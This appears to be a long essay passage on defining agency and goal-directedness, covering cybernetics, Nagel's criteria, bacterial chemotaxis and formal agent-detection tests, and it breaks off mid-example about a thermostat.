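# Defining agency as norm-constrained, goal-directed interaction with the environment

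## What does the definition say, and what would make it circular?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a system that can act rather than one to which things merely happen. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists call people, animals, single cells and computer programs agents, often without settling what acting requires. In 2000 Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, philosophers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, defined agents as "entities which engage in normatively constrained, goal-directed, interaction with their environment".

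The sentence appears on the first page of a paper about autonomy and the emergence of intelligence. Other papers from the same period clarify its purpose. In *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems* (2000), Christensen and Hooker wanted to model "the basic organisational form of life" and show how intelligence gradually develops from it. In *Self-directed Agents* (2001), they contrasted organisms that can adjust their own way of interacting (bumblebees are a simple case) with reactive processes that only natural selection or an outside designer can change. So they needed a notion of agent that would fit very simple organisms as well as people.

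The phrase "their environment" implies a boundary between the entity and everything else. "Interaction" means that each influences the other. For example, a cell takes up sugar, which changes how much sugar surrounds it. Hooker uses the word in a stricter sense in *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, where it covers the organised regulation of exchanges with the surroundings and of processes inside the organism. "Goal-directed" means tending towards an end state or condition from varied starting points and despite disturbances. "Normatively constrained" means that the entity's actions can succeed or fail by some standard, and that this standard limits what it does. The standard need not be moral or social. A hungry animal that digs in the wrong place fails to find food, even though it breaks no rule.

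Goals and norms overlap in this definition. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde treat the two words as interchangeable for the simplest agents, but note that a goal is usually a state to reach and a norm a procedure or limit to respect. Christensen and Hooker tie both to survival. In *An interactivist-constructivist approach to intelligence*, another of their 2000 papers, they describe a system that steers itself by matching the conditions it needs to go on existing (its viability requirements) to its interactions with the world.

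### The words that rival definitions leave open

Definitions of agency multiplied in the 1990s, when researchers were building small autonomous robots and programs called software agents. Barandiaran and colleagues collected several of these definitions and complained that most rely on everyday notions of sensing, acting and having goals, which need explaining as much as "agent" does.

In their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser showed in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996) that without limits on what counts as an environment, perceiving and acting, every program is an agent, because whatever supplies its input can count as its environment, receiving input as sensing, and producing output as acting. But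 Russell and Norvig meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not claim that it sorts the world into agents and non-agents.

Pattie Maes defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment, which leaves "tries" and "goals" unexplained. In another of her definitions, which Franklin and Graesser quote, the goals are those for which somebody designed the system, and a designer is already an agent. Randall Beer defines an agent as an embodied system that pursues goals by "its own actions" during long-term interaction with its surroundings. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) treats agent and environment mathematically as two systems that influence each other and, in general, are both responsible for the resulting behaviour. Calling that behaviour the action of one of them therefore requires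 a further reason. Beer expresses how well the agent fits its environment by whether their joint behaviour satisfies a given constraint, which leaves open who or what sets it.

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each author had started from favourite examples and fitted a definition to them, and they admitted to doing so themselves. They define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and stops, and whose output does not normally affect its later input. It includes thermostats and bacteria, and they accepted both. The problem is that they explain "own agenda" as either an animal's evolved drives or goals "designed in by some other agent", which uses the word they are defining. They also imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what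 George tells it, and count it as autonomous because consulting George is its own agenda. If "own" is that broad, it is hard to see what would not have its own agenda.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman came closer to a definition without such words. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) began with a bacterium that swims up a glucose gradient. Everybody would say that it is going to get food, and hence that it is acting "on its own behalf", yet it is just a physical system. He asked what a physical system must be like for this description to fit, and tentatively answered that it must be able to reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In such a cycle, as in a heat engine, a process that runs by itself drives one that does not. His example was an imaginary chemical system in which a short strand of DNA joins two half-length pieces into a copy of itself,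 while a light-powered motor pushes the copying past the point where it would otherwise level off.

None of these chemical terms refers to an agent, and "on its own behalf" does not follow from them. Kauffman conceded that his definition crosses from facts to values "definitionally", meaning that once people agree to say the system acts on its own behalf, things can go well or badly for it. The chemistry would not persuade someone who doubts that a strand of DNA can act on its own behalf.

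Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is the capacity "to act in the world, for reasons" of one's own. He believes that all living organisms can be genuine causes of change, and he is wary of rigid definitions. His wariness is reasonable for a working scientist, but it leaves "act" and "reasons" undefined, just as Maes and Beer left their terms undefined.

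### The circle and the regress

Every definition leaves some words undefined. It becomes circular when explaining those words requires the notion being defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by describing an agent as "a being with the capacity to act". This is fine as a guide to usage, but it becomes circular if acting is then defined as what an agent does, as opposed to what happens to it. An agent would then be a being with the capacity to do what agents do, and nobody could use that to decide whether a bacterium is an agent and a river is not. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that one has to explain agency and action together, without presupposing either.

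Christensen and Hooker's definition avoids the word "act", but it could still be circular. If a goal is what an agent wants, and a norm is a standard that an agent accepts, then the definition explains agency using terms that already depend on the idea of an agent.

The words "their environment" raise a different difficulty. In one example from Barandiaran and colleagues, somebody may call the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp in an office a "workplace" system, but nothing in the objects themselves makes them one; the grouping serves the person who makes it. In another, the parts of a clock are mechanically connected, but what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on somebody who wants to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1968 that an artefact's identity is on loan from the people who recognise it.

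If a system is a distinct agent only because an observer draws a line around it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to do the same for them, and so on without end. Jonas proposed avoiding this regress by appealing to systems that mark themselves off from their surroundings whether or not anybody is watching, and Barandiaran and colleagues follow him. For Jonas, living organisms are such systems.

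How much force this has depends on what one wants from the definition. An engineer who treats a robot as an agent because that makes its behaviour easier to analyse can stop at the first observer, as Russell and Norvig do. The regress bites only on someone who wants to explain what agents are, observers included. People who work on mathematical models of agents for AI safety have met the same demand. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*

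A forum post lists actions, observations and the boundary between agent and world among the things that a model of real agents must define rather than take as given.

### Why the standard theory does not settle the matter

A well-developed philosophical account of action seems to escape the circle. It goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and above all to Donald Davidson, who supplied its causal part in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Unintentional actions derive from intentional ones. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also their action, because they turned on the light intentionally. An agent is then a being whose inner organisation lets mental states cause movements in this way.

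Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slackens. His mental state has caused exactly the movement he intended, but he has not acted. A defender of the theory has to explain what is wrong with this causal chain. If the only explanation is that it differs from how agents bring about their actions, the theory is circular again.

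The greater limitation here is how much the theory requires of an agent. On the usual reading, beliefs and desires are representations with contents, and an agent must be able to use those contents as premises in reasoning. Davidson thought that this takes language, which would exclude every animal but humans. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals when doing so best explains their behaviour, but the philosopher Kim Sterelny has pointed out that a simpler drive sometimes explains the behaviour as well as a desire would. A bacterium has no nervous system, and hardly anybody credits it with beliefs.

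Defenders can reply that the theory covers only intentional agency and is compatible with more basic kinds. That seems right, but it leaves them without an account. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms. Christensen and Hooker instead start with organisation that a very simple organism might have.

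### Three tests for a proposal

These difficulties suggest what any account of "goal", "norm" and "interaction" has to achieve if it is to make the definition useful.

1. It uses no term that presupposes agency. Words such as "try", "pursue" and "on its own behalf" need replacing with terms that one could apply to a cloud as readily as to a cell.
2. It does not depend on an observer's interests. Somebody has to do the measuring, of course, but two people who want different things from the system should reach the same verdict from the same facts.
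3. It leaves room for failure. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature. An agent obeys those laws too, so its failures must be failures by some other standard.

A definition can pass the tests and still be wrong. It should also agree reasonably well with how people use the word, and a non-circular definition could still misclassify bacteria, people and rivers. The first test does allow loops in the system itself. A cell's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry together, and this loop can be described without mentioning agents. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency in terms of self-maintaining organisation and the regulation of its exchanges with the environment, and they rely on this distinction between a loop in the system and a circular definition when they claim that their definition is not circular.

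### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Kauffman's swimming bacterium is a good test case for such proposals because its behaviour looks purposeful and its mechanism is simple. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has several long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, typically for about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle breaks up and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction.

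Receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar molecules, and a chain of proteins links the receptors to the motors so that the motors respond to the change in concentration over the last few seconds. If the concentration has been rising, the next tumble tends to come later. Runs that happen to lead up the gradient therefore last longer than runs that lead down it, and over many runs and tumbles the cell drifts towards more sugar without ever steering towards it. Biologists call movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

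Even the phrase "up the gradient" describes the cell's movement from an observer's point of view. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the cell encounters only a succession of stronger and weaker concentrations, with no map of where they lie. The third test is harder to apply. Suppose a defect makes the cell tumble at the wrong moments, so that it drifts away from the sugar. The physical description of this drift is no different in kind from that of drift toward the sugar. To say that the cell has failed, we need a standard that doesn't come from our knowledge that bacteria eat sugar or our tendency to want them to do well.

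Many attempts to supply one use the language of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A system's state is the set of values that describe it at an instant, such as the concentrations of the cell's proteins and the direction in which each motor turns. Write $S$ for the state of the cell and $E$ for the state of its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues then express the coupling, the mutual influence of the two, as

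$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$

$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$

The cell and its surroundings each change at a rate that depends on the states of both. $Q$ contains the parameters, such as the viscosity of the water, which affect these rates but stay fixed over the period studied. The two equations have the same form, and nothing in them identifies the cell as the agent.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. The bacterium's tumbling also has an attractor. If someone stirs in extra sugar evenly, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to roughly its old rate.

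Unlike a marble, which stays at the bottom of a bowl without any input, a cell needs a continual supply of energy and material. When a reversible reaction between substances A and B is at equilibrium, it proceeds at the same rate in both directions, so the amounts of A and B don't change. A living cell keeps many of its reactions far from equilibrium, and they run down if the supply stops. Kauffman maintains that agency exists only in systems that are out of equilibrium in this sense. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran goes further and says that agents have their own form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Replacing equilibria with goals is hard to justify, because a marble reaches the bottom of its bowl from many starting points and after many pushes, and few people would say that getting there was its goal.

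## What makes behaviour goal-directed if no mind holds the goal?

A goal is easiest to explain as something in a person's mind. If a woman walks to the station because she wants to catch a train, her desire comes before the walking, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Hardly anybody would explain a bacterium's swimming that way. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and philosophers have instead looked for the goal in the pattern of a system's behaviour, or in the mechanism that produces the pattern. Nearly all of them have had trouble with the example of a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, because it reliably reaches the same end state but doesn't seem to have a goal.

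### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying objects of every kind by their inputs and outputs, leaving aside what is inside them. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap.

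Rosenblueth and his co-authors call an object's behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and tried to clarify it with examples. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition. Someone can fire a gun at random, whereas a torpedo that homes in on a ship has its purpose built into how it works.

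What the torpedo has is negative feedback: the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. A simple equation captures the idea. Write $x$ for the quantity under control and $x^*$ for its goal value. Then

$dx/dt = k(x^* - x)$

with $k$ positive. Whenever $x$ is too low it rises, whenever it is too high it falls, and the gap shrinks. If the correction comes too late or too strongly, the system overshoots, corrects the other way and overshoots again. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

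The cause still comes before its effect here, because the torpedo turns in response to sound the ship has already sent out. Some purposeful behaviour isn't continuously corrected. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. But on the essay's account, the goal must still supply some signal at some time.

But a marble creeping through syrup to the bottom of a bowl obeys nearly the same equation. The 1943 scheme can exclude it only by a separate rule that purposeful behaviour must be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. The marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it. However, the essay's own example of passive behaviour is a soaring bird, which rides on energy from the air. The rule would therefore also exclude a vulture soaring towards a carcass, which is surely as goal-directed as a torpedo.

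### Essential variables and matched responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another founder of cybernetics, worked with limits instead of Wiener's targets. Some of an animal's variables, such as its temperature and blood sugar, are closely tied to its survival and to one another, so a large change in one soon upsets the rest. Ashby called these essential variables, and called behaviour adaptive if it keeps each of them within its limits.

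Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, out of four connected units with swinging magnets. When a magnet swung too far, a switch changed its unit's electrical connections, in effect at random, and kept changing them until the magnets settled. The homeostat could therefore return to a steady state after a push, and could find a new way of returning when the old one stopped working. However, Ashby chose the homeostat's limits himself, whereas an animal that exceeds its limits dies. Ashby's definition does not settle whether that difference gives the animal a standard of its own, which is a question for theories of self-maintenance.

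Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more exact definition in 1950, which he called directive correlation. Suppose an automatic gun tracks an aircraft. Let $C$ be the aircraft's position and speed at the start, $E$ its position and speed when the gun fires, and $R$ the gun's aim when it fires. $E$ and $R$ both depend on $C$, so $E = e(C)$ and $R = r(C)$. The gun achieves a hit, $G$, only if $R$ matches $E$. Sommerhoff called $R$ and $E$ directively correlated with respect to $G$ if they match for the actual value of $C$ and would also have matched for a range of other values. A lucky shot does not qualify, because it would have missed if the aircraft had approached slightly differently. The wider the range, the greater the degree of directive correlation.

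The definition doesn't appeal to wanting or backward causation. It does require that $R$ and $E$ could have failed to match, because otherwise their match would not be an achievement.

### The marble, the thermostat and the bacterium

The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel turned these ideas into criteria that one can apply case by case, first in a 1961 book and then in lectures in 1977. Goal-directed behaviour has *persistence*, meaning that the system compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would keep it from its end state, and *plasticity*, meaning that the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release water into the blood. He also added Sommerhoff's condition that the controlling variables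 be independent, so that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of the others.

A marble in a bowl, a thermostat set to 20 degrees and *E. coli* in a sugar gradient all show persistence. If someone pushes the marble, it rolls back. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the heater comes on and the temperature recovers. Collisions with water molecules constantly knock the bacterium off course, but on average its runs and tumbles still carry it up the gradient. Each persists only within limits. A hard enough push sends the marble over the rim, the heater can't keep the room at 20 degrees on a very cold night, and the bacterium's receptors can't detect a gradient that is too shallow.

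They also show plasticity. The marble gets to the bottom from any point on the side. The thermostat brings the room to 20 degrees from 5 or from 15, but only by heating it. If the room starts out too warm, the thermostat can only switch off the heater and let the room cool. The bacterium can start almost anywhere in the gradient and rarely takes the same path twice.

The marble differs from the thermostat and the bacterium because its displacement and the force that corrects it can't vary independently. When the marble is a small distance $x$ from the centre of a bowl of radius $r$, the force that pulls it back is about $-mgx/r$, where $m$ is its mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. In a given bowl, the displacement therefore fixes the force. No law of nature ties the temperature of a room to the state of its heater in this way. If the thermostat's wire is cut, the room can be freezing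 while the heater stays off. The bacterium is like the thermostat in this respect. Its receptors affect its motors through a messenger protein called CheY, and mutants that lack the protein swim without tumbling, whatever the sugar concentration.

So by Nagel's criteria the thermostat and the bacterium are goal-directed and the marble is not. He was content to include machines. He wanted one account to cover people, organisms without intentions, and artefacts.

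### Whether independence keeps the marble out

The condition is less decisive than it looks, because it is unclear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests the possible answers on pendulums, which come to rest at the bottom of their swing much as marbles do. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature qualifies, because gravity and temperature are independent, yet it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. If two independent forces must restore the end state, as the kidneys and muscles do, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once a magnet is placed under it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds to the blood and not to the other. If disturbances must be independent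 of corrections, no working control system qualifies, because such a system matches its corrections to the disturbances.

Nagel's last version allows disturbance and correction to match, provided that the system's own structure causes the match. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. Once the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that the marble in the bowl also passes this test, because its return depends on the system's structure too. If the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer comes back.

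This reply seems too quick, because a governor disconnected from its engine still has arms that can spread or hang whatever the engine's speed, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force that could take the wrong value. One could therefore restate Nagel's condition to require two parts, one that registers the disturbance and one that corrects it, each of which can still operate when the link between them is cut. The thermostat and the bacterium meet this condition, but the marble does not.

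Bedau uses another pendulum to argue that adding machinery does not give a system a goal. It hangs from a balloon above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He is right, but none of this machinery makes the correction depend on how far the bob has strayed. If a sensor did that, the pendulum would be a crude servomechanism, and many people would begin to say that it was keeping itself upright.

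The repaired condition still has a drawback. Suppes (2012) notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that variables count as independent only relative to the laws known at the time, and Nagel accepted this. In 1961 he had left open whether the class of goal-directed systems has an objective basis. Physicists before Newton held that bodies had natural places and regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, until later physicists with better theories reclassified them. It is less worrying for the classification to depend on current physics than on what the observer wants. But Nagel also suspected that it might depend on the observer's perspective, and the independence condition does not rule that out.

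Watson's *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* offers another way to exclude the marble. It treats goal-directed behaviour as delayed gratification, meaning that a system gives up a short-term gain for a larger one later. A marble at rest in a shallow hollow will not climb the ridge to reach a deeper hollow beyond it. But this criterion fits problem-solving better than it fits the simplest cases, because a thermostat makes no such detours either, and the bacterium makes them only by accident, when a random tumble sends it the wrong way.

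### Missing goals and surplus goals

Okasha (2022) concludes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness. The paper's example is a salmon on its way to the stream where it hatched, when the stream has dried up. The salmon would have no goal if having one required receiving signals from it. A torpedo in an empty sea also receives no signal from any ship, yet anyone who knows how it works would say that it is searching for one.

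Nagel's view could solve this problem because it defines goal-directedness by how a system's parts are organised. The salmon can be heading for a dry stream without receiving any signal from it, provided that the salmon would have reached the stream from many starting points and past many obstacles if there had been water in it. This works well when the goal used to exist or easily might have, but badly for an alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone, because we can't say what would have happened if he had come near one. His activity seems to be a search because he has an idea of the stone, and the theory would then need a mind to explain his case.

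The problem that one behaviour can fit several goals is harder to deal with. Many freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright took the goal of this behaviour to be constant light and its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else that goes with the light, such as avoiding predators. As long as light, oxygen and safety vary together, the same movements persistently and plastically secure all three.

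Experiments can distinguish between some of the candidate goals. If someone puts a candle under the thermostat, the room gets cold while the thermostat stays at 20 degrees, so it regulates its own temperature, not the room's. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, which suggests that its behaviour tracks what binds to its receptors. Formal tests exist that infer goals from interventions of this kind. The end state that best fits the bacterium's behaviour is a pattern of receptor binding, rather than food, energy or survival, which come later in the causal chain.

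Okasha recommends looking inside the system instead of at its behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr had already done this, proposing that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it and encodes its end point. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too, and nobody calls it goal-directed; in Suppes's summary, it lacks persistence. Okasha adds that genes respond too much to their surroundings for the genome to be a fixed set of instructions. He prefers to look for an internal state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and that the system compares with its actual state.

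That might account for the alchemist, but it has the odd result that a thermostat would have a goal and *E. coli* perhaps wouldn't. The thermostat's dial setting is a fair candidate for such a state, but *E. coli* responds only to recent changes, and nothing in it obviously stands for a place with more sugar.

Okasha thinks that if no common mechanism turns up, we should conclude that people project goals of this sort onto nature. Tadpoles turning into frogs and salmon swimming home work in quite different ways, and may have in common only that both seem to us to be aiming at something. There is good psychological evidence that people see purpose too readily. The variety of mechanisms is weaker evidence for projection, since a pendulum clock and a quartz watch also work differently and both are clocks. Goal-directed systems might likewise share an organisation, in which sensing and correcting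 are separable, and we could find that organisation in a cell whether or not the cell reminded us of ourselves.

### Guidance from a larger field

Persistence and plasticity describe what goal-directed systems do, but don't explain how any physical thing can do it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds the system and directs it. A field can be a chemical gradient, a pattern of light or a gravitational field.

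One of their main examples is the dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung and leaves the pile as directly as it can, over stones and through grass, before another beetle steals it. The beetle needs its eyes, brain and legs, but none of these contains the direction to travel, which comes from polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. A stored sequence of footsteps would go wrong at the first bump, but the light is there wherever the beetle starts, which explains its plasticity, and wherever a stone pushes it, which explains its persistence.

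This is a persuasive account of guidance, but it is less clear that the field supplies the goal. A beetle can use the sky to keep to a straight line whether it is walking towards the dung pile or away from it, so the goal of moving away must come from something in the beetle. Babcock and McShea themselves say that the field alone is not enough to predict whether an entity in it will behave in a goal-directed way.

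Babcock and McShea also accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it towards an end. The marble must then qualify as well. Nagel wanted to avoid this conclusion, warning that if nearly every process counts as goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything. Babcock and McShea can accept it because they rely mostly on a second notion, agency, to tell processes apart.

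They define agency as control of a system by fields inside it. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current drags away from the beach with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Both movements are directed, but the current directs the first swimmer from outside. In the second swimmer, a large-scale brain state, the wish for quiet, directs smaller motor centres, which direct the muscles. They borrow their sense of control from Daniel Dennett: one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. Agency comes in degrees, and the more levels of such control a system contains, the more agency it is likely to have. A rock has next to none, a bacterium has a little, a beetle has more and a human being has a great deal.

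Surprisingly, on this account a bacterium outside any gradient has more agency than one climbing towards food, because nothing outside is steering the first, even though it will starve. A beetle also gains agency when its eyes are covered and it loses its way. Babcock and McShea welcome this, and say that organisms do best by surrendering some agency to the environment. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the rotating mass of air directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

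The field account seems to set no clear limit on what has agency. A sealed box with a magnet and a steel ball in it contains both a field and the thing the field directs, so the box should have a trace of agency too. The account also relies on a boundary between inside and outside, which Babcock and McShea admit is often blurred, and it gives no way to decide whether that boundary belongs around the box or around the shelf it stands on. Finally, it separates goal-directed interaction from agency, which Christensen and Hooker's definition joins, because on the field account guidance from the environment takes agency away.

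### Whose goal, and why a miss is a failure

Together, these accounts show that a system can have a goal, in a modest sense, without a mind. Such a system has an end state, a part that detects departures from it, and a separate part that corrects them. These are all physical facts, and none of them requires wanting or backward causation.

They do not show that the goal belongs to the system. One householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and another could set it differently. Bedau argues that no further fact about the dynamics could show this. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The object moves exactly as a marble in a bowl on a kitchen table would, but its movement serves a goal because keeping its balance is good for the creature. He thinks the ordinary marble has no goal because its movement benefits nothing. Bedau rejects another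 observer-based answer, that a system has a goal when somebody takes an interest in its end state. He argues that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

A beneficiary has to be something that can be better or worse off. Bedau thinks this is true of a plant but not of the vortex in a draining bath, although both need a supply of water to continue. He concedes that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, which he does not provide.

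Without a theory of this kind, nothing can count as failing to reach its goal either. Suppose the bacterium whose defect carries it away from sugar ends up where sugar is scarcest, from any starting point and after any disturbance. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, it is then reaching a different goal. Bedau makes the same point about malfunctioning systems in general. One example is the thermostat beside the candle, which keeps itself at exactly 20 degrees while the pipes in the house freeze.

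## Can a formal test tell which systems have goals?

It is easier to decide whether describing the thermostat as if it had a goal is helpful than whether the goal is really its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind around the easier question, and several groups of computer scientists have since developed mathematical tests based on it. Some of these tests need only a record of what a system did, while others need experiments on the system or a full description of how it works.

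### Dennett's stances

Dennett observed that people predict different things in different ways. To predict where a stone will land, they use its speed and the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. To predict an alarm clock, they assume it will do what its maker designed it to do (the design stance). To predict a chess opponent, they ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do next. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he thought people could properly take it towards anything whose behaviour it predicts well, including machines.

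*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The intentional stance is of little use for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The paper replaces Dennett's game-playing computer with part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This part can play at a high level without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

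*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes Dennett to hold, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This omits his view that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective matter. But how much the stance helps depends on what other ways the observer has of predicting the system. Someone who could calculate the movement of every molecule in a thermostat would gain nothing by supposing that it wants 20 degrees.

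### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues replaced the human observer with a calculation. It uses the sequence of a system's inputs, $x$, and outputs, $y$, to compare two families of descriptions. A *device* description is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the history so far. An *agent* description consists of a goal, written as a function that scores outcomes, and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for that goal.

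Let $M_d(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed outputs, averaged according to how plausible each description was beforehand. Let $M_g(y \mid x)$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If both families start out equally credible, Bayes' rule gives

$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \dfrac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$

The researchers tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's possible goals were the balloons. In the device descriptions, it reacted only to its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path more than 200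 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did.

The method tolerates some mistakes. It classified one triangle as an agent even though the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. But it takes a system's goal to be whichever one best fits the system's path, so it allows no more regular failure than Nagel's tests of persistence and plasticity do. If a triangle always moved away from the blue balloon, nobody using the method would conclude that it wanted to reach the balloon but regularly failed to.

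The result also depends heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. When the agent descriptions allowed only one goal, the device descriptions did better by a factor of about a trillion. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way, the agent descriptions did better by a factor of about 700 trillion for the same path.

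An observer who allows every description that a computer could carry out still has to decide how to weight them. One standard choice is to give shorter programs more weight. But any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out the best actions, so the agent description's advantage stays limited however long the record is. If the observer also penalises slow programs, everything may look like an agent, because the time needed to work out the best actions isn't counted against agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. That may be sensible, but no fact about the triangle determines how heavy the penalty should be. They acknowledge this and call the result a subjective probability.

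Another objection, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so the method may classify it as an agent with that goal. The grid experiments have a similar weakness. A path towards a balloon shows that something had a goal, but the goal may have been that of the experimenter, who could dictate the triangle's moves.

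### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The rock does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

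$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. The cheese is where it was, but choosing left now gives the better chance, 0.70. A mouse that switches to left is responding to what its choices do. A mouse that goes on choosing right is not.

The mouse has to become aware of the change, but "aware" seems like a word that a definition of agency should avoid. Kenton and colleagues use repeated rounds instead. The experimenter changes the ice for every round, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and compares its new rule with its old one.

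A further experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Given enough experiments of this kind, the paper's algorithms identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals. The paper proves that the answer is correct under certain assumptions, including one that real mice don't meet, which is that every agent makes the best choice in every situation.

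### The rewired heater

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of heating it. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and the heater would bring the room to 25 degrees if it ran nonstop. The thermostat switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off above that, so the room stays close to 20.

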